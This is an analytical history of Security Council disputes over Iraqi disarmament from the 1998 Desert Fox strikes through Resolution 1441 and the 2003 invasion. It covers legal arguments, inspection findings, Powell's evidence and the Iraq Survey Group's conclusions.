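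Aircraft can destroy only what planners know about. Simon Webb, a British defence official, told the Inquiry that his ministry could not assure anyone that air power alone would deal with Iraq's weapons. After the bombing, Iraq refused to let the inspectors back in, so outsiders also lost their best source of information. Annan recalled asking all year what would happen after any bombing and never receiving an answer.

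### Did the Council's old permission still apply?

The United States and Britain did not ask for a new authorization. They argued that the Council had, in Greenstock's words, "implicitly revived" the 1990 authorization when it condemned Iraq's "flagrant violation" in Resolution 1205.

Russia and China answered that only the Council could decide to enforce its resolutions. The Iraq Inquiry adds that the Council had written "flagrant violation" rather than the recognized legal phrase, "material breach". Greenstock admitted that his use of the resolution seriously annoyed the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, who had not meant to allow that use.

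The objection is stronger than the British argument, at least on Resolution 1205. Russia could have vetoed the resolution, and it explained before voting that the text did not permit force. It is hard to find an implied permission in a text that passed on that understanding. Britain and the United States could point to January 1993, when they had bombed Iraq without a new resolution, but France had joined them then, whereas in 1998 it stayed out and deplored the events that had led to the strikes.

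Greenstock remembered every other member criticising the strikes, although Japan and Slovenia supported them. Sweden had been willing to back force as a last resort, but only if the Council decided on it. Nobody proposed a formal condemnation, which the United States and Britain could have vetoed. Marc Weller, a Cambridge professor of international law, argues that the worst damage came later, because several governments resolved never again to vote for a finding of breach that others might use to justify a war.

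### Spying through UNSCOM

Iraq's accusation that inspectors were spying for the United States turned out to be partly true. In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that American spies had worked undercover in UNSCOM's teams. The Washington Post reported in March that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge.

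Scott Ritter, an American, had led UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq hid its weapons. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) writes that the planners of Desert Fox used information from inspections extensively to target palaces, security offices and military sites. He gives no source, but American planners would probably have used such information once they had it.

In the inspectors' defence, they depended on national intelligence to know where to look. Through friendly governments, for example, UNSCOM reached a defector from Iraq's security services, whose description of the units that hid weapons proved very accurate. (The same man passed on a second-hand story that Iraq had a nuclear bomb, which UNSCOM and the IAEA investigated and dismissed.)

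Some secrets about Iraq's weapons were also hard to separate from secrets about Saddam's personal security. UNSCOM believed that the Special Security Organization, which helped protect Saddam, also directed the hiding of weapons. During a surprise visit to a food laboratory, inspectors found that the organization had a "Biological Activities Staff". According to Ritter, the unit tested the food and other things that came into contact with Saddam and his senior officials. Inspectors had to investigate such a unit, but what they learned could also help a government that wanted to overthrow him.

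Inspectors' need for intelligence justifies governments in giving them information, but not in using them to collect information for other purposes, especially without their knowledge. Annan thought it "entirely untrue" that Iraq would have disarmed willingly if not for UNSCOM's methods. He also thought Butler's leadership had made the claim easier to believe, and recalled that Russia had joined Iraq in denouncing Butler as untrustworthy.

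### The no-fly zones

American and British aircraft were also patrolling Iraq's skies on a disputed legal basis. In April 1991, after Saddam's troops had crushed Kurdish and Shia uprisings, the Council adopted Resolution 688. It demanded an end to the repression, insisted that Iraq admit aid organizations and asked governments to contribute to relief. Only ten members voted for it. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against, and China and India abstained.

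The United States, Britain and France set up the northern no-fly zone that month and the southern one in August 1992. They said the patrols supported Resolution 688, but the resolution did not mention no-fly zones, invoke Chapter VII or authorize force. Britain had a better argument, that states may use limited force without the Council's approval to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but many governments rejected it. The humanitarian purpose was real, at least in the north, where about three million people lived outside Saddam's control by 1998.

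France left the no-fly zone patrols after Desert Fox, saying their aim was no longer humanitarian. Iraq began firing regularly at the aircraft, and American and British pilots bombed its radars and missile batteries in response. Iraq never shot down a manned aircraft. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002* lists enforcement of the zones as part of the deterrence that helped contain Iraq, which suggests France was right that the patrols' purpose had changed.

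### What would have counted as disarmed?

The Council had ordered Iraq to give up all its banned weapons without specifying how complete the proof had to be. In the October 1997 debate, Egypt's ambassador pointed out that inspectors would always find it hard to say that nothing remained to be destroyed, and asked the Council to define the goal itself. Butler was wary of giving Iraq a fixed list of tasks because he feared that Iraq would complete the list and keep whatever UNSCOM did not know about. In June 1998 UNSCOM gave the Council a list anyway, reasoning that if Iraq could account for its most important weapons, the other gaps would probably matter less.

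Ritter proposed a different standard. He had resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998 because he thought the Council and the United States were not supporting tough inspections. Two years later he argued that Iraq had achieved "qualitative disarmament" as early as 1997, by which he meant that it had lost any meaningful ability to make or use banned weapons. He thought "quantitative disarmament", accounting for every last weapon and component, was nearly impossible because Iraq had destroyed so much without keeping records.

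His case is strongest on chemical weapons. A useful production run needs several hundred tons of ingredients, which are hard to hide. Iraq could have scattered the equipment among civilian factories, but to use it, Iraq would have had to assemble it in an arrangement that inspectors would recognize. The 550 missing mustard shells had little military value, because an effective artillery attack needs thousands.

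Ritter is less convincing on biological weapons. He concedes that Iraq could still make small amounts in a laboratory, but argues that it could not build a real programme without a great deal of money and foreign technology. Iraq lacked these partly because of sanctions, which he wanted lifted. Without sanctions, safety would have depended mainly on import controls and monitoring, and Iraq had just shut the monitoring down.

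Braut-Hegghammer (2004), in *Disarming Iraq*, finds the same disagreement in the Council after Desert Fox. China, France and Russia wanted a new agency that would only monitor Iraq. The United States and Britain wanted it to finish the disarmament work too, since inspectors may not know what to watch if they do not know what a country has kept. But even a full accounting would not have made Iraq permanently safe because, as Braut-Hegghammer points out, Iraq would still have had its scientists and civilian equipment it could use for weapons. Ritter's standard was therefore more practical for a Council that had promised to lift sanctions, provided its members would act together if Iraq obstructed the monitors again.

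### Resolution 1284 and Iraq's refusal

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement for UNSCOM. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in the spring of 1999 made the negotiations harder. The Council had not authorized the bombing, and Russia bitterly opposed it.

In Resolution 1284 the Council made UNMOVIC responsible for both disarmament and monitoring. UNMOVIC's staff would work for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, and the commission would list the key tasks Iraq still had to complete. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days after the new monitoring system was running, the Council intended to suspend the embargo on civilian goods for 120 days at a time.

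Resolution 1284 extended the reverse veto, so that a permanent member could also end a suspension of sanctions by vetoing its next renewal. This was an early form of snapback, a rule under which sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It gave the United States a safeguard against Iraqi cheating, but it also meant that companies would hesitate to invest in Iraq, because the embargo might return within months.

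China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Iraq rejected the resolution, calling UNMOVIC a repackaged UNSCOM and insisting on a complete end to sanctions. Iraq also had less to gain from admitting inspectors than before, because the resolution removed the limit on its oil exports whether or not it let them in, and its smuggling income was growing. The abstentions gave it some reason to hope for better terms later. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

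### Why agreement broke down

Commercial interest is easy to overrate as a cause of the split. French and Russian companies had valuable contracts in Iraq, but Costa Rica, Kenya and Sweden, which had much less at stake, also criticized Desert Fox. France and Russia had also voted for the four unanimous resolutions passed between November 1997 and November 1998.

Sanctions fatigue probably mattered more. In March 1998 the French president, Jacques Chirac, told Blair that sanctions were killing children, as Blair's press chief paraphrased it. Such concern helps explain why France and others wanted a clear route out of the embargo, but it does not explain the abstentions of October 1997 very well, since a travel ban on a few officials would not have hurt ordinary Iraqis.

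Distrust of American aims best explains why the members could agree to condemn Iraq but could not agree on the consequences. The United States wanted Saddam gone, and other governments feared that it would treat any finding of a violation as permission to attack. After Desert Fox, they had good evidence for that fear.

Iraq tried to divide the Council but did not always do it well. Members argued over how much it mattered when Iraq blocked a few inspections and allowed the rest, but they united against Iraq when it defied the Council openly, as it did in November 1997 and twice in 1998. Its worst mistake was probably to stop the monitoring just as the Council was preparing the review that Iraq's friends had wanted.

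Braut-Hegghammer traces the split to a more basic disagreement over whether Iraq was still dangerous. In February 1998 the British government's intelligence committee judged that inspectors had destroyed or brought under control "the vast majority" of the weapons Iraq had in 1991. That progress made the disagreement possible, because some governments concluded that the job was nearly finished and that Iraq should get something in return. The United States and Britain, remembering how often Iraq had lied, worried more about what remained.

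## 2002 to 2003: Resolution 1441 and the invasion without a second resolution

In September 2002, nearly four years after the inspectors had left Iraq, the United States took its case back to the Security Council. According to the Iraq Inquiry, President George W. Bush had been pursuing regime change since the end of 2001. Tony Blair wanted to stand with the United States, but British government lawyers consistently advised that regime change was not a lawful aim. Blair therefore pressed Bush to work through the UN and give Iraq an ultimatum to disarm. On 12 September Bush challenged the General Assembly to deal with Iraq, and four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return without conditions.

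### A text with two readings

The United States and Britain thought the inspection rules of 1999 were too weak and wanted a new resolution first. The negotiations took more than eight weeks. France and Russia opposed any use of force without firm evidence of a new violation and another Council decision, and the United States did not want to depend on such a decision. Greenstock, still the British ambassador, called the positions "irreconcilable". The drafters deliberately left the text ambiguous about how serious a violation had to be, who would judge it, and whether a second resolution would have to authorize force. Britain persuaded the United States to base the resolution on disarmament rather than on wider American complaints against Iraq.

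On 8 November all fifteen members, including Syria, voted for Resolution 1441. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, using the phrase it had left out of Resolution 1205 in 1998. The United States and Britain held that a material breach revived the 1990 permission to use force. Ireland's ambassador preferred the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a material breach violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, but that definition does not settle whether anyone may go to war over such a breach.

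In paragraph 2 of Resolution 1441, the Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration and a failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach. The word "and" joined the two conditions, so on a natural reading a false or incomplete declaration was not enough by itself. The Council would receive a report of any such breach "for assessment".

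Paragraph 12 required the Council to meet immediately after such a report "in order to consider the situation". A government could read this as a promise that the Council would decide what to do, or only that it would meet. In paragraph 13 the Council recalled its repeated warnings of "serious consequences". Members had not agreed that this phrase included war, as they had with "all necessary means" in 1990. However, the Council's president had used "serious consequences" in January 1993, shortly before France, Britain and the United States bombed Iraq.

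After the vote at the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". He said any further breach would come back to the Council for discussion, but if the Council then failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing UN resolutions. Greenstock also ruled out automaticity and said Britain would expect the Council "to meet its responsibilities". The Iraq Inquiry notes that his statement did not directly address the need for a second resolution, because Britain needed ambiguity to secure consensus.

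Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador, said that all ambiguity about the automatic use of force had disappeared. He said the Council would judge how serious a violation was and decide what followed. Lavrov conceded that the wording was "not ideal" and warned against interpreting it unilaterally. China's ambassador, Wang Yingfan, said the Council would take a position only after the inspectors had reported non-compliance, whereas Negroponte had said that any member state could make the report. Mexico was the most explicit and insisted on "prior explicit authorization" for force. Syria said it had voted yes after the United States, Britain, France and Russia assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

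Council members could all reject "automaticity" because they meant different things by it. France used the term to mean going to war without a second Council decision, while the United States meant going to war without another Council meeting.

A clearer text would probably have failed. France or Russia could have vetoed one that authorized war, and American officials later told the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, that they would not have accepted one that required a second resolution. The ambiguity helped by keeping the Council united, and Iraq accepted the resolution five days later. But the ambiguity only postponed the dispute over whether war needed a second resolution. Blair and his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, expected to seek one if Iraq committed a further breach.

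### What the inspectors found

Inspections resumed on 27 November under Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who led the IAEA. Their teams could now enter presidential sites like any others, freeze all movement around a site, and interview Iraqis in private or abroad. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives these totals up to March 2003:

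| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites not inspected before | 88 | 27 |

UNMOVIC did this with a fairly small team. At the end of February it had 202 staff in Iraq, only 84 of them inspectors (United Nations, 2003). Iraq promptly let the inspectors into almost every site. Blix called this cooperation on "process" and thought strong outside pressure might well explain it.

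Cooperation on "substance" was much worse. Iraq's declaration of 7 December gave no new evidence on the questions UNSCOM had left open. Iraq may have had little evidence to give after destroying so much in secret, but Blix thought such a well-organized bureaucracy should have been able to find more documents. Iraq did eventually name many people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction. Blix reasoned that if Iraq still knew who had destroyed the weapons, it should also have records of how many they had destroyed. UNMOVIC asked 54 scientists for private interviews but held only 14 before it left.

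The clearest violation was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq itself had declared. UNMOVIC's experts found that it could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and on 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it. In a joint statement with UNMOVIC, the IAEA (2003) counted 72 missiles and 47 warheads destroyed between 1 and 17 March. Blix gave a lower figure in his last briefing, saying that 50 of the 75 missiles Iraq had declared as deployed were destroyed (UN Security Council, *4768th meeting*, 2003). The higher figure probably includes training missiles and others that Iraq had not deployed. Half the declared warheads and 98 percent of the engines were still intact.

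Inspectors also found 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. They destroyed 14 mustard gas shells that UNSCOM had found in 1997 and left behind. Iraq dug up the remains of bombs it had built for biological agents. Together with those UNSCOM had excavated earlier, they accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq said it had destroyed at the site. Two of the bombs still contained liquid that tested positive for anthrax. These finds supported parts of Iraq's account of 1991, but inspectors could not determine from them how much anthrax Iraq had made.

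On 7 March Blix told the Council that Iraq had become more active since the end of January. He would not call its cooperation "immediate", as Resolution 1441 required, because it had come three or four months late. Even with Iraq's active help, he expected verification to take months rather than weeks or years.

The American government had lost patience long before then. On 18 December, three weeks after inspections resumed, Bush reportedly told his advisers, "We've got what we need now, to show America that Saddam won't disarm himself." When Bush met Blair on 31 January, the military campaign could begin around 10 March. That timetable did not allow Blix the several months he needed.

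### Powell's evidence

On 5 February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, tried to convince the Council that Iraq was hiding weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors had told American intelligence. By the time the inspectors left, they had found little to support his main claims:

| Subject | What Powell told the Council | What inspectors found |
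|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most American experts thought Iraq wanted them for uranium centrifuges | The IAEA found evidence only of a rocket programme |
| Mobile biological factories | Iraq had at least seven | UNMOVIC found none |
| Chemical agent | Iraq had at least 100 to 500 tons | UNMOVIC found empty warheads and a little old mustard agent |
| Concealment | Iraq cleared sites before inspectors came | UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of visits in advance |

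The inspectors' failure to find chemical or biological weapons did not disprove Powell's claims about them, because the inspectors may have been looking in the wrong places. The nuclear claims were easier to test. In January, before Powell spoke, ElBaradei had said that the tubes appeared to suit the rockets Iraq said they were for, as UN News (2003) reported. By March his agency had studied Iraqi design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. It could explain why Iraq had changed the tubes' tolerances, the permitted variations in their dimensions. It also thought Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges.

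Powell replied that a European country where Iraq had tried to buy such tubes had evidence that unguided rockets did not need such tight tolerances. He also reminded the Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. That was a reasonable warning against trusting the agency too much. But in 2003 the IAEA had far more access than before the Gulf War, and his point about 1991 did not address the evidence it had examined about the tubes.

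Several governments had also given the IAEA documents about an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The agency concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were not authentic. Powell had not used them in his presentation, though in January Bush had cited a British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Four days after ElBaradei announced the finding, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted it and said that the United States had expressed concern about the documents' veracity when handing them over. The IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, though the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never sought any.

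Powell argued that Iraq should not be able to shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. He was right that Iraq had to show it had disarmed. But governments asking the Council to support a war also had to convince its doubtful members that war was necessary, and they could not do that by pointing to Iraq's missing records. Blix made a similar point in his last briefing, saying it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

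### The failed second resolution

Bush agreed on 31 January to seek a second resolution. He did so to help Blair, whose party and voters strongly disliked the idea of war without one. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a short text stating that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. France, Germany and Russia answered that the conditions for using force had not been met and that inspections should continue.

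Half of the elected members had changed in January. The three sponsors could count on Bulgaria, while France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria wanted to continue inspections. That left Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The sponsors needed five of these six to reach nine votes, and they also had to avoid a veto.

On 10 March Powell counted seven solid votes, with Chile, Mexico and Pakistan uncertain. His count must have included the three African members, whose votes the British Foreign Office considered "reasonably secure" two days later. These three depended more on foreign aid than Chile or Mexico did, so their support would fit the research on vote-buying. But earlier that month they had told a British minister that they wanted the permanent members to agree, which was a good reason to hesitate regardless of aid.

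The sponsors had revised their draft on 7 March. Under the new text, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. This would have given the United States another reverse veto, because it could have blocked that conclusion.

To win over Chile and Mexico, Blair offered a separate statement with six tests for Iraq to pass in about ten days. For example, Saddam Hussein had to admit publicly that he had hidden banned weapons, and Iraq had to send scientists abroad for interviews and surrender mobile biological factories. Iraq could have sent the scientists quickly, but it could not surrender factories it did not have. Blix reminded Greenstock that UNMOVIC still had no clear evidence that Iraq possessed any banned weapons.

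The tests won no support. Several members objected that the draft still seemed to authorize force, or wanted to wait for UNMOVIC's own list of tasks. The Americans disliked the tests because they might delay the war, and Bush told Blair there should be "no more deals". President Ricardo Lagos of Chile had been willing to look for a compromise, but he told Blair that strong French opposition would make the vote a token one, which would be hard to join.

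On 10 March Jacques Chirac said on television that "regardless of the circumstances, France will vote 'no'". British ministers quoted this as a refusal to accept war under any conditions. But the reason Chirac gave in the same answer was that France saw no grounds for war "this evening", and he had said earlier in the interview that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. He expected the draft to fall short of nine votes anyway, so that France would not need its veto.

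Chirac's statement made a compromise harder, but it did not by itself defeat the resolution, since the sponsors did not have nine votes and Russia had also threatened a veto. On 14 March Chirac told Blair that France was willing to discuss a shorter timetable for inspections, as long as the resolution contained no ultimatum or automatic use of force. By then Blair had decided to go ahead with the Americans. He had told Bush on 11 March that Chirac's remarks "gave some cover" for ending the negotiations. The next day he told Bush that he would publicly blame France.

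Straw advised Blair not to risk a vote they might lose. If they dropped the draft, Britain could keep relying on Resolution 1441, whereas a defeat would show the world that the Council disagreed. Blair also worried that if negotiations ended too long before Parliament voted, France or another member might win a majority for its own resolution.

On 17 March Greenstock announced that the sponsors would not put their draft to a vote. In the discussion that followed, apparently only Britain, Spain and the United States thought all alternatives to force had failed. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The next evening the House of Commons supported the war by 412 votes to 149, and the attack began the following night.

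### Why France refused to go along

Voeten's outside-option model predicts that a permanent member will often accept a resolution it dislikes when a strong state is ready to act without Council approval. Resolution 1441 fits the prediction well. France and Russia accepted the finding of material breach and a threat against Iraq, and in return the United States accepted renewed inspections and another Council meeting. But France refused to accept a second resolution in March 2003, when the American threat to go to war was even more believable.

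The simplest explanation is that the United States had little left to offer France. France wanted months of inspections, and Bush was reluctant to offer even a few extra days. If the war would be much the same with or without a resolution, France had nothing to gain by approving one. It could follow its own judgement and its voters, who overwhelmingly opposed the war.

The United States had little reason to offer more, because it did not think it needed the resolution. Bush told Blair, "The second resolution is for the benefit of Great Britain." Blair would suffer much of the political damage from acting without one. American officials did want Britain's support, and compared going to war without it to playing football without the quarterback. But Bush had told Blair that he would find another way to involve Britain if the resolution failed.

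France may also have hoped to make the war harder for the United States by refusing its approval. If Blair had lost the vote in Parliament, the Americans would have lost their most important ally shortly before the attack. The British ambassador in Paris thought France was mainly trying to keep the sponsors below nine votes so that it would not have to use its veto. Blair thought France, Germany and Russia were building a rival centre of power. The French could have had both aims and also thought the war was a bad idea.

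### How the revival argument worked

Britain's legal case depended on the permission the Council had given in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The argument went like this:

1. In Resolution 678 the Council let states use force to carry out its resolutions on Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 it made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's disarmament. The ceasefire suspended the permission to use force but did not end it.
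3. A material breach of Resolution 687 removes the basis for the ceasefire and revives the permission.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach but gave it a final opportunity before that finding took effect.
5. Iraq failed to cooperate fully, so it missed that opportunity and committed a further material breach.
6. The Council had to discuss the breach, but did not have to decide anything before states could use force.

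The text gives this argument some support. Its opening paragraphs recall the authorization in Resolution 678 and the ceasefire conditions, and paragraph 12 uses "consider" rather than "decide". Straw also told Parliament that most Council members had opposed an explicit requirement for a second resolution. But the resolution did not explicitly renew the permission to use force, even though its sponsors knew the phrase that had authorized force in 1990.

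The weakest steps are the last two, because they let individual governments judge whether Iraq had missed its opportunity. Resolution 1441 sent reports to the Council "for assessment", not merely for information. France, Russia and China also voted for it after insisting that the Council would decide what to do next. The United States had told them that the resolution contained no hidden triggers, so they seem to have had little reason to expect a phrase about Kuwait from 1990 to be used as one.

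Goldsmith also had doubts, and in a draft of 14 January he advised Blair that Resolution 1441 would not by itself authorize force. He then discussed the negotiations with Straw, Greenstock and American officials, who argued that 1441 did not require a second resolution. In his formal advice of 7 March, Goldsmith still thought a second resolution was the safest course, but said that "a reasonable case can be made" for the revival argument. He warned, however, that a court might well decide that paragraphs 4 and 12 required another decision by the Council.

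He added that the argument would work only with "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. Blix and ElBaradei reported the same day that Iraq's cooperation was improving, which made the argument harder to make.

The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer wanted a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that it would be, if Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. His office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had failed to do so, and the next day Blair's private secretary replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". Neither letter mentioned the opinions of UNMOVIC or the IAEA.

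In his public answer of 17 March, Goldsmith set out the revival argument without the doubts in his advice of 7 March. He told the cabinet the same day that Iraq was plainly in material breach and that the 1990 authority had revived. Most ministers had not seen the earlier advice, and those who had did not ask him why his view had changed.

### The legal objections and the Iraq Inquiry

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to invade. In her resignation letter, she called an unlawful use of force on such a scale a crime of aggression. She pointed out that the Foreign Office's lawyers had consistently advised, before and after Resolution 1441, that Britain needed another decision by the Council.

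The Dutch government supported the invasion politically but sent no troops to fight in it. In 2010 an official commission under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, concluded that the war had no adequate mandate in international law. The commission did not think Resolution 1441 could reasonably be read as permitting individual states to use force. Kofi Annan also rejected the British case. He warned before the war that military action without the Council's authority would seriously lack legitimacy and support, and in 2004 he told the BBC that the invasion was illegal under the UN Charter.

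The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it found the way the government reached its legal position "far from satisfactory". Blair himself decided that Iraq was in breach, and his precise grounds remain unclear. The Inquiry thought senior ministers should have examined the question with formal advice and the cabinet should have known about the legal uncertainties. It rejected the more serious accusation that Goldsmith and Blair's office had made a secret side deal or misled the cabinet.

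Britain claimed to be upholding the Security Council's authority while knowing that most members did not support its actions. The Inquiry concluded that this undermined the Council's authority, and that the war was not a last resort because diplomacy could have continued.

Britain replied that twelve years of resolutions would mean little if the Council never enforced them. This was a serious argument, but mainly one for persuading the Council to act. It does not justify letting two or three members enforce the Council's decisions when the others want to wait.

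### Carnegie's plan for inspectors with an army

The main alternative to both war and ordinary inspections had been available since August 2002, when *Iraq: A New Approach* (Mathews 2002) proposed "coercive inspections." Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, drew on discussions with former inspectors and military officers, including Rolf Ekeus, the first head of UNSCOM.

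Under the plan, the Council would create a multinational force to accompany UNMOVIC and the IAEA. The chief inspector would choose the sites and decide whether soldiers should go with the inspectors, and the military commander would decide how many to send. The force would close the roads and airspace around a site at short notice and attack Iraqi forces that violated the closure. It would have riot-control units in case Iraq sent crowds of civilians to block it. Mathews suggested an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, an air-mobile brigade in eastern Turkey and at least two brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Most of the troops would be American, but ideally every permanent member would contribute some.

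If Iraq refused to comply, the Council could authorize war, or the United States could overthrow Saddam itself. Mathews thought Saddam would give up his weapons programmes only if he believed he would otherwise lose power. She argued that the United States therefore had to promise not to attack as long as inspections were working, because otherwise Iraq would have every reason to keep any weapons it had for self-defence.

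Mathews expected the American threat of war to make Council members more likely to accept the plan. France, Russia and China wanted to protect the Council's authority, and might approve an armed inspection force if they thought the alternative was an American invasion. Resolution 1441 partly supported this reasoning, because fear of an invasion had helped produce a unanimous vote for tougher inspections. But the members' support had limits. The resolution provided only UN guards for the inspectors' facilities, and Mexico welcomed the absence of "armed inspections".

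The plan would have been most useful in the 1990s, when Iraqi officials kept inspectors waiting outside buildings while others removed the evidence. In 2002 and 2003 UNMOVIC could usually get in without soldiers. Its main problems were missing documents and scientists who were afraid to talk. An armoured regiment would not have helped much with either, and might have made the scientists more afraid.

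A lasting military threat could still have helped. Both Blix and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, acknowledged that military pressure had contributed to Iraq's cooperation. But the invasion force could not wait in the region indefinitely, as Straw told Annan, so its presence also created pressure to start the war. A smaller force designed to support inspections might have stayed longer, though it would have needed willing host countries and regular replacements. Straw made a similar proposal to Powell in December 2002, that they postpone military action because inspections and the threat of force were containing Saddam.

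Mathews left open who would decide that Iraq had failed to comply. She preferred a new Council authorization for war but left the United States free to act without one, so France and the United States could have had much the same argument they had in March 2003. The force would also have collected a great deal of intelligence. After the spying through UNSCOM, Iraq would have suspected the Americans of using the intelligence to prepare an attack, and Mathews warned that Washington would have to resist the temptation to misuse it.

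I think the plan was better than invading in March 2003, because it would have given inspectors time to answer questions that the war's supporters were treating as settled. But it depended on the United States promising to leave Saddam in power if he complied. Bush was unlikely to promise that, because he had been trying to remove Saddam since the end of 2001.

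## What was found after the invasion, and why Iraq was not believed

The American troops who invaded Iraq carried protective equipment because their commanders expected to face chemical weapons. Iraq used none, and the soldiers who searched suspected sites during the fighting found no stockpiles. They were looking for weapons to secure rather than evidence of what had happened to the weapons. Looters soon stripped many of the sites, and both Iraqis and coalition troops burned documents.

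In June 2003 the US Defense Department set up the Iraq Survey Group, with British and Australian members, to investigate more systematically. The group's first head, David Kay, reported in October that it had found remnants of weapons programmes but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, published the main findings in September 2004 (Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence, 2004). By then the group had scanned about 36 million pages of Iraqi documents, questioned Saddam Hussein and his ministers, and searched lakes and rivers with underwater sensors.

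### The end of each programme

The group found no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons. Duelfer dated the end of each programme separately in his key findings, which open with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*:

| Programme | When it ended | What Iraq still had in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1991 | Scientists whose skills were fading, and some enrichment papers and equipment |
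| Chemical | 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile | A few old munitions, and probably enough industry to make large amounts of mustard agent within three to six months |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed the weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the programme in late 1995 | Some seed stocks of bacteria, and civilian equipment that could have supported a basic programme within weeks or months |
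| Long-range missiles | Iraq kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 but later designed new ones | Al Samoud 2 missiles, and designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres that never reached production |

Iraq disarmed only partly in 1991. From 1992 to 1994, with UNSCOM's inspectors in the country, it greatly expanded its biological factory at Al Hakam. It installed fermenters of five cubic metres and put up buildings for others ten times as large. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq abandoned the biological programme only when it decided that discovery would ruin its chances of getting sanctions lifted.

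The old chemical munitions were less surprising. Iraq had told the UN that it could not find about 500 of the 28,500 unused chemical munitions it had in January 1991, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq's chemical weapons programme*. Iraq's stock of conventional ammunition was too large for the group to check completely, so it may have contained a few more. The group also found that the Iraqi intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories from 1991 to 2003 and had tested poisons on people, but it had no evidence that these laboratories were making chemical or biological weapons.

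Duelfer's most disputed judgement was that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran. The group found no written plan and no officials whose job was to make one. Saddam's lieutenants said they knew what he wanted from long association with him and from occasional remarks. The Independent reported that one former science adviser expected Saddam to restart everything but had never heard him say so explicitly. Many of these witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution and could compare accounts with one another. Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), a critical blog post, argues that Duelfer badly needed an admission from Saddam because the other evidence was so thin.

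Duelfer anticipated the objection that no written plan was found, arguing that Saddam's government rarely wrote such things down, so the absence meant nothing either way. That may be true, but by that reasoning almost nothing the group failed to find could have counted against his conclusion. There is better evidence that Saddam wanted to keep the option open. For example, Iraq stopped its former nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it gave many of them large pay rises.

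### How the intelligence agencies went wrong

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical ones again. President Bush later appointed a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman to find out why the agencies were wrong. In *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, the commission found that almost the only thing they had got right was that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

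The agencies had very little information about Iraq's weapons programmes. After the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no source of its own in Iraq reporting on them. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officers had serious doubts about Curveball before Colin Powell spoke to the Security Council in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. His speech also used information from another source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency already knew to be a fabricator, but whose reports it had never recalled.

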